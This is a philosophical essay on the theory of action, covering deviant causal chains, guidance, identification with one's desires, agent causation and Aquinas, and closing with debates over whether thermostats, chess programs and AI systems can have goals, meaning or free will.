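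Bishop's condition allows for the frog, because it requires that the movement would have been different if the agent had aimed at something else. But someone other than the agent can make this true. Kelley imagines a doctor who reads a patient's mind, sees an intention to kick, and fulfils it by tapping the patient's knee with a hammer. The doctor would have produced the kick despite various obstacles. The kick depends on what the patient intends, but the doctor controls it.

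Markus Schlosser proposed that an intention must cause the movement by virtue of its content, that is, what the agent intends to do. The content does matter in the climber's case, since the idea of dropping a man unnerves him. But the idea of pushing the man off a ledge might have unnerved him just as much and loosened his hands in the same way. So what he wanted to do does not explain why he made that movement rather than another. Torbjörn Tännsjö objected that when somebody kicks a ball, many small movements of the leg are not responses to the content of the wish to kick it. Di Nucci notes that a causalist can reply that the kick is intentional under the description "kicking the ball" but not under "lifting the leg by 12 centimetres".

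Wayne Wu uses psychology to describe what the climber's movement lacks. At any moment a person could respond to many things in many ways, and an action requires selecting one response to one thing. In Wu's view, an intention makes this selection by directing attention. The climber could grip the rope harder, call for help or let go, but his hands loosened without his wish selecting any of these responses.

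Shepherd's solution is based on control, which he describes as a capacity to make one's behaviour match one's plans repeatedly and flexibly. A professional tennis player, for example, can repeatedly place the ball in a small area of the court. To judge a single performance, Shepherd starts from the actual circumstances, including how anxious or rested the agent is, and considers what would happen if those circumstances varied. The behaviour has a non-deviant cause if it meets three conditions.

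1. It matches the plan about as well as the agent's behaviour normally does in such circumstances.
2. It came about by a route that leads to this degree of success often enough in those circumstances.
3. The plan is one of its causes.

On this account, the climber's hold did not loosen in the right way if nerves would usually have made him tremble or grip harder. The account works well for flukes, such as the shot that lost Shepherd his last school basketball game. His opponent's frantic intention to score produced an ugly flip of the ball, and a strange spin carried it into the basket.

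But a deviant chain can be reliable. A climber's hands might always loosen when he thinks of dropping someone. His wish would then regularly lead to what he wants by the same route, so he seems to meet all three conditions. Shepherd could reply that this climber's behaviour is not flexible. If he planned to wait until the other man had reached a ledge, his hands would still loosen at once. This reply depends on whether the plan affects how and when he moves, not merely on how often he gets what he wants.

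Kelley accepts the awkward result that Davidson's climber had a small degree of control over dropping his companion, but denies that it was the kind of control that intentional action requires. On Kelley's theory, an agent controls a movement by aiming at it and achieving it other than by accident, provided that the explanation lies mainly in the agent's own body and mind or in means the agent uses. Kelley assumes that the climber intended the drop, and attributes some control to him because the intention would have unnerved him in many similar situations. This may be a reasonable view of control, but it leaves the definition of intentional action incomplete, because we still need to know what kind of control such action requires.

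### A spider on strings

Harry Frankfurt thought causal theories went wrong by looking at what happens before a movement. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), he argued that any causes one could name might also produce a mere bodily movement. In his view, whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person is guiding it as it happens.

Frankfurt called behaviour purposive when something is in place to correct it if it goes off course. A person's pupils widen purposively when the light fades, but the person does not guide them. In action, the agent guides the movement. The nervous climber's wish makes his hands loosen, but he is not in a position to correct or stop the movement, so he does not guide it.

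An agent can guide a movement without constant effort. Frankfurt described a driver who is coasting downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction, and does nothing to change them. The car is still under his guidance because he is prepared to intervene and can do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci explains that this makes guidance a passive kind of control. If guiding a movement were itself something the agent had to do, we would be explaining one action by another.

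Frankfurt also argued that action is not limited to creatures that act for reasons. A spider walking across a table moves its own legs. If a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls, the legs may move in the same pattern, but the spider is not walking. This seems to be the same difference as between a woman raising her arm and somebody else lifting it. On Davidson's account, every action is intentional under some description, so a spider without desires and beliefs could not act.

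A defender of Davidson could reply that spiders do have intentions. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* ask whether we can be sure that they don't, and cite research on spider cognition. But even if we were sure that an animal had no intentions, we would still see the difference between its walking and the boy's pulling.

Explaining what makes the guidance the spider's own is harder. Its steps are corrected by something inside it, but so is the width of a person's pupils, and the person does not guide that. Causalists have an answer for human action. Kieran Setiya says that when someone acts intentionally, the desire to do so continues to guide the behaviour as well as causing it. He uses guidance to repair the causal theory. But guiding must be more than continuing to cause, since the climber's wish might keep him trembling until the rope had slipped through his hands. Di Nucci, by contrast,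 thinks that control makes something an action, and that it need not come from the desires and beliefs that causalists count among the action's causes.

### What Aquinas would say is missing

The climber does not let go voluntarily, any more than the woman who knows that she is digesting does so voluntarily. Yet he seems to meet the definition of the voluntary in question 6 of the *Summa*. Nobody pulls his hands open. He knows the end, which is to be rid of the weight, and sees how loosening his hold would achieve it. Unlike the woman's knowledge that she is digesting, his knowledge helps to produce the movement.

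Aquinas could point out that the climber never willed to loosen his hold. He wished to be rid of the weight, but wishing for an end is not yet choosing the means. The sailor in the storm was also afraid, but he willed to throw his cargo overboard, and his will moved his arms. The climber's hands moved without any command from his will or reason.

In question 17 Aquinas follows Aristotle in saying that the heart and the sexual organs can move involuntarily when something a person sees or imagines rouses a passion. Reason does not command such movements. The climber's hands moved in the same way, so Aquinas could say that reason did not command them to loosen the rope.

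But a command could go wrong in the same way as a wish. Suppose the climber commands his hands to let go, and is so horrified at himself that they open before he can carry out the command. Aquinas held that a command and the act that carries it out are a single human act, related as form and matter. He could therefore say that the climber's command and the movement of his hands are not one act. That seems right, but it does not explain what would have made them one.

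Aquinas cannot give this answer about animals, because he thought that only a creature with reason can command. A sheep might see a wolf and want to get away, and its legs might jerk with fear in a way that happens to carry it to safety. The movement would come from within the sheep, and the sheep's apprehension of the wolf would have helped to cause it, but the sheep would not have run. To exclude the jerking, Aquinas would have to say that the sheep's appetite must move its legs in the way that appetite normally does, so he faces the same difficulty as Davidson.

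Aristotle could exclude the climber by requiring that it be in a person's power not to do the act, since a man who cannot keep his grip does not let go voluntarily. But Davidson invented the climber while trying to define this power. He had suggested that a person can do something intentionally if he would do it given suitable desires and beliefs. This is not enough, because the climber might loosen his hold as a result of such desires and beliefs without doing so intentionally. A causal theorist therefore could not use Aristotle's requirement to complete the definition without first solving the problem of deviance.

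### Whether an action has parts

Some philosophers who follow Anscombe think that no repair to the causal theory can succeed. In *Über das Problem des Handelns* (2013), Douglas Lavin criticises what he calls the decompositional approach, which treats an intentional action as something inward and something outward joined by an ordinary causal relation. He objects that this separates the agent's own view of the action from what happens in the world. If the wish and the loosening are independent, the wish can cause the loosening in many ways, and "the right way" may mean only "the way it happens when someone acts intentionally".

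On this view, what the climber's movement lacks is the order of means and ends that Anscombe found in the man's pumping, not some further part. If somebody asked the climber why he was letting go, he would reject the question and say that he could not hold on. We can therefore use Anscombe's question to reach the right verdict about him without describing the causal chain.

Causalists reply that their opponents have a similar problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument for this by Sarah Paul. Suppose the climber instead thinks "I am letting go" before his hands have moved, and the thought so alarms him that they open. His thought causes what it represents, but he is not acting. Anscombe's followers would say that this thought is not practical knowledge. But if their reason is that practical knowledge must produce the act in a special way, they too need to say what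 that way is. They can avoid this by denying that intentional action can be defined in simpler terms, but their account then explains less.

John Hyman instead blames Hume's theory of causation, and holds that the difficulty disappears if causes act through powers and dispositions. On this view, one could say the climber's loosening hands manifest his tendency to panic rather than his desire to be rid of the weight. This describes the difference well, but leaves open what makes a movement the manifestation of a desire.

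Speaks compares Davidson's position with the causal theory of perception. To see a tree, a person must have an experience that the tree causes, but again not every causal route will do. A doctor might notice the tree and stimulate the person's brain to produce an experience of one. Few people would conclude from this that a person can see a tree without being affected by it, and science may have to describe the causal route that seeing requires.

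Davidson gave up the definition but kept the causal theory. He thought that intentional action involved only desires, beliefs and other familiar states and events, with no mysterious act of will, even if nobody could say in simpler terms how the mental states must cause the action. Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. The causal theory does explain part of the difference between Larry's two reasons, since only his desire for a haircut caused him to go. But if that desire had made him so agitated that he stumbled through Gus's door by accident, it would also have caused him to arrive, even though he would not have gone in to get a haircut.

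## A man whose unnoticed resolve ends a friendship

A causal theorist can hope to exclude the climber, because his wish loosened his hands only by making him nervous. David Velleman's paper "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992) describes a man whose mental states bring about what they aim at without any such accident. He meets an old friend to settle a small difference. The friend makes some offhand comments, the man answers more and more sharply, and they part for good. Later, he realises that his grievances had hardened over the previous weeks into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had made his remarks sharp.

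The man's desires led to a resolve, and the resolve shaped what he said, which is how desires and resolves normally work. Yet he may feel that the decision formed in him without his making it and took effect without his help. He might say that his resentment, not he, had been speaking.

### The missing agent

Velleman calls the causal theory the standard story of action. In his version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which moves the body, as happened with the man at the meeting. He objects that the story contains no agent, because mental states cause other mental states, and these cause movements, while the person is only the place where this happens.

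The conditions that causal theorists use to exclude the climber do not obviously exclude this man. The content of his resolve affected what he said, and his remarks may have been flexible too, since he might have brought up another thing if his friend had apologised for the first. So the causal theory seems to imply that he ended the friendship intentionally. Anscombe can avoid this verdict because, if somebody had asked the man during the quarrel why he was ending the friendship, he would have said he did not know he was doing that.

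But Velleman's complaint also covers addicts who wish they could resist and people who act half-heartedly because they are depressed or tired. These people usually know what they are doing. Velleman thought the standard story described their defective actions well enough but left out the agent's part in what he called "human action par excellence".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Alfred Mele replied that a person who takes part in an action badly still takes part in it. For Mele, the agent is the human being who acts, and a person who acts on a motive he rejects is still acting. The causal theory was never meant to explain what makes an action wholehearted or free. Mele's reply answers the charge that nobody acted at the meeting, but it leaves open what a person adds to an action when he takes part in it fully.

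### Three addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, offered an account of this before Velleman raised the problem. People have desires about their own desires, which Frankfurt called second-order desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave a drug, to know what it is like, without wanting the craving to make him take it. Frankfurt was more interested in someone who wants a particular desire to move him to act. He called this a second-order volition, and held that a person identifies with the desire by forming one.

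Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction and always struggles against it, but always loses. He wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. Because he sides with that desire, he can say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, and may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he does not care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt counted all very young children and all animals that have desires as wantons. *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that a third addict, the willing one, wants his craving to move him and would do whatever was necessary to get it back if he lost it.

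The man at the meeting had not noticed his resolve, so he could not take sides for or against it. The wanton doesn't take sides either, but that is because he is indifferent, whereas this man might have fought the resolve if he had known about it. If he is glad afterwards that the friendship is over, he then identifies with the resolve, but that can't change what he did at the meeting.

In 1975 Gary Watson objected that second-order volitions are only more desires, so it is unclear why they should represent what the person himself wants. The unwilling addict's wish to abstain might come from a strict upbringing that he now resents. He would then need a third-order desire to endorse the second-order one, and so on without end. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and wrote that when someone commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If a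 man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he has decided that no further question remains.

This answer depends on what decisive commitment is. If it is something the person does, Frankfurt has explained the agent's part in one act by his part in another. If it is a state the person merely finds in himself, he could be estranged from it too.

### A motive that nobody can disown

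Watson suggested that an action is a person's own when his values motivate it. Velleman replied that people can be estranged from their values too. For example, a man may still feel guilty about resting on a Sunday afternoon years after he stopped believing that idleness is a sin. Velleman therefore looked for a motive that a person cannot step back from while deciding what to do.

In making a decision, an agent compares the reasons that his various motives give him and then adds his support to one of those motives. Velleman asked which mental state could play this role. It could not be one of the motives being compared, because the person might reject it. Velleman proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Suppose a man wants to hurt his friend but has better reason to keep him. This desire then strengthens his wish to keep the friend, which may prevail even if it was weaker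 at first. The man cannot reject the desire to act in accordance with reasons by deliberating, because asking whether he should care about reasons is already asking for a reason. At the meeting, however, he never considered whether his grievances justified losing a friend, so this desire did not strengthen his wish to keep the friend.

Velleman understood reasons as considerations that make an act intelligible to the person doing it. The idea goes back to his 1989 book, in which the main motive of all human behaviour is a desire for self-knowledge. *Practical Reflection* (1992), a review of the book, explains that people can get true beliefs by fitting their beliefs to the facts or the facts to their beliefs. Velleman thought we seek self-knowledge mainly in the second way. A man who expects to make peace with his friend therefore has a motive for doing so, because otherwise he will not understand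 himself.

Mele objected that a desire cannot be the agent, since agents deliberate and decide, and desires do not. Velleman claimed only that the desire plays the agent's role, but it is doubtful that any one desire could. Anyone who acts for reasons must have a desire to act for some reason or other, but that desire would not help them choose between motives, because resentment supplies reasons too. A desire to act for the best reasons would help, but a reckless man can lose that desire and still be an agent.

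Hornsby (2004) argues in *Agency and Alienation* that adding such a state to the causal story brings "too little too late". It is too little because whole human beings act, not states inside them, and too late because the person is already involved in the desires and emotions that lead to the act. A woman's resentment is hers even if she wants to be rid of it. Hornsby contrasts this with anarchic hand syndrome, in which a brain injury causes a person's hand to move against her will.

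Hornsby also describes a woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening paper before catching the bus home. She expresses no deep values and hardly deliberates, but nothing is wrong with her agency. If so, an action can be free of defects without any special state that represents the agent's standpoint. Hornsby thinks full agency is an ideal that people approach to different degrees, through capacities such as self-control and sensitivity to reasons.

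### Where a person stands

Michael Bratman agrees with Velleman that the causal theory does not explain self-government, but his account starts with plans rather than a motive that nobody can disown. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody choosing a holiday finds Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive. Once he intends to go to Daytona Beach, he can stop deliberating, book a hotel and arrange other things around the trip, but only if he does not keep changing his mind.

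Some plans are general policies, such as exercising once a week. Bratman gives a special place to policies about which of one's own desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. A man might have a policy of giving no weight to old grudges, though he can reconsider it. Bratman holds that such policies have the authority to speak for the person because they help to make him the same person over time, by connecting what he decided last year with what he does now and intends for next month.

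This account can explain why the man's resolve did not represent where he stood, even though it was an intention and may have lasted for weeks. Because he had not noticed it, he could not fit his other plans around it. He might, for example, have bought theatre tickets for himself and his friend for the following month.

But people can be estranged from their policies as well. A woman who has refused every invitation for ten years may feel that she is still following her mother's rule. If she must endorse the policy before it can represent her, the regress starts again. If she need not endorse it, its having organised her life for ten years seems a poor reason to say that it represents her. People can also fully endorse an act that breaks one of their policies. A man who decides that this one grudge is justified, and ends a friendship over it after careful thought, may care more about that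 act than he ever did about the policy.

### The staff, the hand and the man

Other philosophers say that the agent himself is a cause, and that no combination of his states can replace him. In *Human Freedom and the Self*, Chisholm (1964) took his main example from Aristotle's *Physics*, where a man moves his hand, the hand moves a staff and the staff moves a stone. The staff's motion causes the stone's, and events in the muscles and brain cause the hand's. Chisholm called it "transeunt" causation when one event causes another. But he held that the man himself, and not another event, causes at least one event, probably in the brain. He called this "immanent" causation.

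Chisholm's argument was about responsibility. If a man's beliefs and desires caused him to shoot somebody, and he wasn't responsible for having them, he could no more have refrained than if a hypnotist had made him do it. If nothing caused the shot, nobody was responsible for it. So if the man was responsible, he must have caused the shot himself, and nothing can have caused him to cause it. Chisholm accepted that this makes each of us a "prime mover unmoved", which some people say only God can be.

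One objection is that people do not seem to do anything to their own brains, and may not even know they have them. Chisholm replied that a man who picks up a staff also moves particles of air and takes the pressure off blades of grass, and he may not know that he does. Chisholm found it harder to say how a brain event that the man causes differs from one that just happens. The difference cannot be a further event in the man, such as an effort of will, because that event would then be the cause. Chisholm could say only that the man caused the event in one case and not in the other. He added that causation between events is no clearer, since we cannot say what it is for a flood to cause a dam to break, beyond saying that it does.

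We can, however, compare dams that have been through floods with dams that have not, but no such comparison would show whether the man at the meeting or his resentment caused the brain events behind his sharp remarks. Agent causation also does not by itself meet Davidson's challenge. If Larry himself caused his trip to the barber, we still need to know whether he went for the haircut or the soda. Chisholm allowed that motives influence people without forcing them. He imagined an official who would never ask for a bribe but could not bring himself to stop somebody from leaving $10,000 for him behind the garage. This explains how a temptation can be partly resistible, but not what makes one motive the reason the official acts.

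Helen Steward gives agents a less godlike power in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). She thinks that many animals can act, because they can settle matters that were open until the moment they act, such as whether and when a leg will move, and could have refrained. In her view, the whole animal makes the movement, and the processes in its brain are part of how it does so. The man at the meeting therefore acted each time he raised his voice, if he could have kept quiet.

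On Steward's view, an animal can settle something only if earlier events and the laws of nature have not already settled it. So if determinism is true, no cat has ever stalked a bird, and it would be odd if physicists could discover this about cats. If determinism is false, she still has to explain why indeterminism gives the cat control over its movements rather than just making them a matter of luck.

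### What the man at the meeting knew

Chisholm named Aquinas as an opponent. He quoted Aquinas's claim in question 6 that every movement of the will proceeds from God as first mover, and concluded that God would then be in the hypnotist's position. But for Aquinas, an act is the agent's because it comes from the agent's own appetite, as informed by the agent's knowledge, whatever first moved that appetite. Aquinas therefore needs neither an unmoved human mover nor a special desire in place of one.

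The man's resentment belonged to his own appetite. Whether he also had the knowledge that Aquinas requires depends on how we describe his act. He knew that he was answering his friend sharply, so his remarks were voluntary, as other acts from anger are, but he did not know that he was ending the friendship.

One could reply that the thirsty sheep does not know it is pursuing an end either, and that question 6 requires only knowledge of the end. The man's resolve must have involved some idea of a break with his friend, or it could not have directed his remarks towards one. On this reading, he had imperfect knowledge of the end and ended the friendship voluntarily in the way that the sheep goes to drink.

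The comparison with the sheep is awkward because the sheep perceives the water with its senses, and nobody can perceive the end of a friendship that way. Only a rational creature could have such a goal, yet the man's resolve worked without his reasoning about it. The two grades of knowledge in question 6 do not seem to allow for this.

Ending the friendship more plausibly fails the condition, because the idea of a break played no part in the man's judgement about what to say. On this reading, he resembles the man who let off the catapult while showing how it worked. However, the catapult went off by accident, whereas the man at the meeting had a motive he did not know about, which was helping to bring about the break. He may also be to blame for not knowing, since someone who has been brooding for weeks can ask himself why he is so angry.

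### Two meanings of "own action"

In question 1, Aquinas distinguished human acts, which come from deliberation, from mere acts of a man, such as rubbing one's chin absent-mindedly. Ally (2025), in *Action, Reason and Will*, sees this as a forerunner of Frankfurt and Velleman's distinction between actions and mere activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* reports that a number of recent theories of practical reasoning rely on a similar distinction. Ally rejects the distinction because skilled drivers and tennis players may also pay little conscious attention to their movements, and nobody doubts that they are acting. For Ally, a Freudian slip of the tongue is probably an action that is unintentional under some descriptions. One could say the same of the man's remarks, which were unintentional under the description "ending the friendship".

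Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "own action". A movement can be a thing's own because the thing produces it, as the spider produces its steps until the boy starts pulling the strings. A movement can also be a person's own because he endorses it, meaning that he accepts the motive that produces it as one to act on. Frankfurt needed both meanings to describe the unwilling addict, who takes the drug to satisfy a desire that is literally his but can also say that an alien force is moving him. The man at the meeting produced all his sharp remarks himself, and he may even have endorsed them as answers to his friend, but he did not endorse ending the friendship.

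A movement can be somebody's own in either sense without being so in the other. The wanton addict produces his movements but takes no stand on the desires behind them. A patient who is glad that a physiotherapist is lifting her arm stands behind a movement she does not produce. The two senses call for different evidence. We can find out whether the spider is walking by looking for strings. We could find out whether the man stands behind the break with his friend only by seeing what he does once he has noticed his resolve, for example whether he phones to apologise.

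## Thermostats and chess computers, whose goals come from a designer

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the room cools. When it bends far enough, it touches a contact and completes a circuit that starts the furnace. As the room warms, the strip straightens and breaks the circuit. Turning the dial moves the contact, which changes how cold the room must get before the furnace starts. A thermostat responds to the results of its own working, so if somebody opens a window, it keeps the furnace on for longer. A medieval clock, by contrast, ran at its own pace whether or not it showed the right time. One might ask whether the man who ended his friendship endorses what he did, but nobody would ask that about a thermostat. It is harder to say whether the thermostat at least produces its own movements in pursuit of a goal.

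A simple chess program starts from the position on the board and lists every move the rules allow. For each move it lists the opponent's possible replies, then its own answers to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the positions at the end of these lines with a formula its programmer wrote, which might count a queen as nine points and a pawn as one. Then it works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always choose the lowest score and the program the highest, and plays the move with the best resulting score. If taking an undefended knight would lose the program a rook two moves later, it leaves the knight alone, as a human player who saw the trap would.

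An engineer decided that the thermostat should keep the room warm, and a programmer decided what the chess program should count as a good position. Philosophers disagree about whether this prevents the goals from belonging to the machines.

### Treating a machine as a player

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that one could put off this question by asking how people predict what such machines will do. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict the next move of a chess computer. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to its circuits, which would take an absurd amount of work. From the design stance, one assumes that every part does its job and follows the program step by step. From the intentional stance, one works out the most rational move for a player with the computer's goals and information. ("Intentional" here refers to states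 that are about something, such as beliefs and desires, and not only to acts done on purpose.)

Dennett said that the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, which means working out what a machine will do from how it was designed. An opponent would do better to take the intentional stance and treat the machine as an intelligent player. Predictions from either stance can fail if the machine breaks down, but those from the intentional stance also fail if the machine works perfectly and its program fails to find good moves.

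In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people could explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whatever its origin. He did not claim that the computer really had beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) later held that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. To predict what it will do, one attributes to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then works out what a rational agent would do. By this method, the program declines the knight because it knows it would lose a rook, and the thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room is warm enough.

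The method works on some unlikely things. Dennett recommended that gardeners in places with late spring storms plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground, but that one can trick it into taking the second best. If successful prediction were enough for having beliefs, lightning would have them. Dennett's word "voluminously" presumably helps to exclude it, because we can predict little from lightning's supposed wants except where it will strike, whereas from a person's beliefs and desires we can help predict how she will vote and what she will hide from her sister. But volume is a matter of degree, so on this view a thermostat differs from a person only in how much we can predict about it.

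### One mechanism or many

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett asked why anyone should explain behaviour by thoughts and wants when chemical explanations are deeper and more precise. He answered that thoughts and wants can reveal a pattern that chemistry would miss. An animal looking for food may dig, climb, swim or keep still, in response to various sights, sounds and smells. These episodes have nothing in common except that each time, the animal had evidence that it could get food by doing what it did. Bennett thought it would be a poor justification to say that we often don't know the chemistry.

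Bennett therefore proposed a "unity condition", under which a thing has thoughts and wants only if they unify some part of its behaviour that no single mechanistic account would unify. The thermostat fails this test because everything it does follows from its switch closing at 66 degrees and opening at 70, which can be explained without treating 68 degrees as a goal. Bennett concluded that it is false, not just unnecessary, to say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 68 degrees. He thought people already reason this way. If they learned that a simple link between a fly's position and the movement of a chameleon's tongue explained every catch, they would doubt that the chameleon had been thinking about flies.

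Davidson took Bennett to mean that a creature could lose its thoughts when somebody discovered how it worked. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it.

The chess program is a harder case for this test. The positions in which it avoids a trap may have no arrangement of pieces in common, so no rule as simple as the one about 66 and 70 degrees will cover them. A single procedure of searching and scoring does produce all its moves, but any description of that procedure must mention the scores, which Dennett would call the program's desires. The program therefore seems to meet the unity condition better than the chameleon does, at least within chess. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, says the condition has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artefacts, so it does not matter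 that a programmer chose the scores.

### The bird and the red pellets

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought it mattered how a thing came to be organised as it is. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), he argued that a thing acts for reasons only if the meaning of its internal states explains what it does. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes his remark that "The thinking must explain the doing." It is not enough for a meaningful state to cause a movement. In Dretske's example, a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word at a high pitch, but the glass would have broken even if the word had meant something else.

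To show how meaning could do more than this, Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause, a distinction he summarises in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004). Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement. The hardware and the program are structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse has this effect. Similarly, an event in an animal's brain may trigger a movement, while the meaning of that event explains why it came to trigger movements of that kind.

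Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out what Dretske required for a movement to be an action.

1. The thing has a type of internal state that is correlated with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The thing learns to make a certain kind of movement when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. At first it pecks at all sorts of things. Its visual system enters a particular state whenever red pellets are in view, and because the pellets taste good, that state comes to make the bird peck. If the state had been correlated with red pebbles, the pecking would have brought no reward and the link would not have formed. So the state now controls the pecking partly because it indicates red pellets. For Dretske, this means the bird pecks because it thinks there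 are red pellets in front of it.

The thermostat meets the first condition, since the strip's bending is correlated with the temperature. That correlation also explains why the strip controls the furnace, because no engineer would have used a strip that bent at random. But this explanation depends on what the engineer knew. The thermostat has learned nothing, so the bending gives it no reason to turn the furnace on, even though it gave the engineer a reason to connect the strip to the furnace.

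Dretske reached the same conclusion about the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Some internal state of the plant must track the season and cause the change, and botanists say it does so "in order to" attract pollinators. Bauer reports that Dretske rejected that phrase because the plant would change colour whether or not any pollinators came. Natural selection may have favoured plants that did this, but no individual plant started doing it because of what had happened to it earlier.

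### Why learning should matter

Dennett asked why the link between a state and a movement has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin is not satisfied with the reply that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents, and it would not persuade Dennett, who was willing to treat them as believers. Butlin suggests that an agent should also have some independence from what its designers knew. If an engineer connects a thermostat to a cooler by mistake, it will keep chilling a cold room, because nothing that happens in the room can change its wiring. A bird eating pellets, by contrast, would stop if they began to taste bitter.

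However, this is a reason to value the ability to learn, which is different from having learned. Imagine a machine that learned to sort ripe fruit from unripe before its owner switched off its ability to learn. A factory then builds an exact copy. Both machines will sort fruit in exactly the same way, but on Dretske's view only the first acts for reasons of its own. History can matter to what a thing is, as it does with a sunburn, but it is odd that only one of these machines should act for its own reasons today just because of what it did last year.

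Dretske's three conditions show how a state that indicates something could come to control a movement, but they also leave out Aquinas's requirement that the creature have an end in view when it moves. A rat that keeps pressing a food lever from habit, even after it has come to dislike the food, could meet all three. It learned to press because the sight of the lever once went with food, but no idea of the food need be guiding it now.

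Dretske seems to have been undecided about machines. He told Dennett in correspondence that an artefact could acquire meaning of its own by learning, but could not have it when first made. Butlin notes with some surprise that in 1993 Dretske called real artificial intelligence impossible, because nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. The view he gave Dennett fits his three conditions better, and many programs now learn.

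### Borrowed meaning

John Searle, another American philosopher, drew a related distinction between original and derived meaning. An encyclopedia has derived meaning, because it contains information only by virtue of people writing and reading it. A woman's thought that it is going to rain has original meaning, because it is about rain without needing a reader. Searle held that a computer's symbols are like the print in the encyclopedia, so a number in the chess program stands for the value of a queen only because the programmer and the players use it that way.

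One of Dennett's examples seems to support Searle. Somebody takes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters and installs it in Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa had the same size, weight and metal. The machine accepts the first Panamanian coin put into it. What people are using the machine for, rather than anything inside it, determines whether it has wrongly accepted a foreign coin as a quarter or correctly recognised a quarter-balboa.

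But Dennett thought the same was true of human beings. He imagined someone who wants to sleep until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry and protect his capsule. The robot must find energy, escape danger and perhaps make alliances with other robots, so it has to set lesser goals for itself, some of which may turn out badly for the sleeper. On Searle's view, the robot's states have only derived meaning, because it is a device for keeping somebody else alive. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described animals as survival machines for their genes, so if the robot's meaning is derived because its design serves the sleeper, ours is derived too.

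One objection is that meaning can only be borrowed from something that has it, and genes have no purposes, so people's thoughts cannot have borrowed their meaning from genes. Dennett admitted that it seemed strange for literal meaning to depend on a process that has purposes only metaphorically. But the objection does not show that the robot's meaning must remain borrowed. Once the robot is making alliances that its sleeping owner never thought of, there may be nobody whose use of its states could give them their meaning.

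Bennett rejected an assumption on Dennett's side, that we can say what a thing believes only by appealing to the purposes for which something else made or selected it. People attributed thoughts to animals for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. Bennett looked instead to how the animal behaves, and would behave, in various surroundings. This history does not settle the matter, since people also talked about water before they knew what it was made of. But an owner's intentions seem to matter in the case of the drinks machine mainly because it can respond in so few ways. If it went looking for quarters and turned down other coins it could have got, its behaviour would give us a better idea of what it was after.

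### Free will as the best explanation

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) makes Dennett's approach less dependent on the observer. Dennett had said that being predictable from the intentional stance is what makes something an intentional system. List treats success in explaining a system's behaviour this way only as evidence that it is an agent. If we can explain the behaviour well only by treating the system as an agent, then it probably is one, much as physicists believe in gravity because it explains what they observe.

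List holds that a thing has free will if it meets three conditions.

1. Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List illustrates the third condition with a man who raises his arm at a committee meeting because he intends to vote yes. Without the intention he would not have raised it, and with the same intention in similar circumstances he would have raised it again. An exact description of his brain would be a worse explanation, because he would still have raised his arm if a few neurons had fired differently. However, a climber whose hands always loosened at the thought of dropping someone would meet both requirements without letting go on purpose.

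The second condition seems to exclude any computer whose program fixes what it will do next. List answers that one can describe the same system at different levels. Given the exact state of every circuit, only one outcome may be possible. But a description of what the system believes and wants leaves out most of that detail, so it may be compatible with several outcomes. List thinks the possibilities that matter to free will are those in our best explanation of the system as an agent. When political scientists explain why people voted for one party, for example, they assume those people could have voted for another. A sceptic could say the less detailed description only conceals which outcome was bound to happen. List's reply depends on his claim that the higher level is as real as the lower one and explains the behaviour better.

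List does not think free will requires unpredictability. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink because they know what he likes, but he still chooses it. He also thinks it does not matter that many AI systems wait for instructions, since a hibernating animal is still an agent when it wakes up. He separates free will from consciousness and from moral responsibility. Great apes may well have free will, but they largely lack the understanding of right and wrong that moral responsibility requires.

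List denies free will to both the thermostat and the chess computer. He thinks we should attribute it only when treating something as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. One can instead describe the chess computer as a device that turns each position into the next by a fixed rule, which is to make the highest-scoring move. List concedes in a footnote that this description may not eliminate choice from the explanation if the scores are needed to state the rule. A table giving the computer's move for every possible position would avoid the scores, but nobody could write one out. List also says that an AI system may have free will if it is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible. Dennett's remark about the designers suggests that strong chess computers were already close to that level of complexity in 1971.

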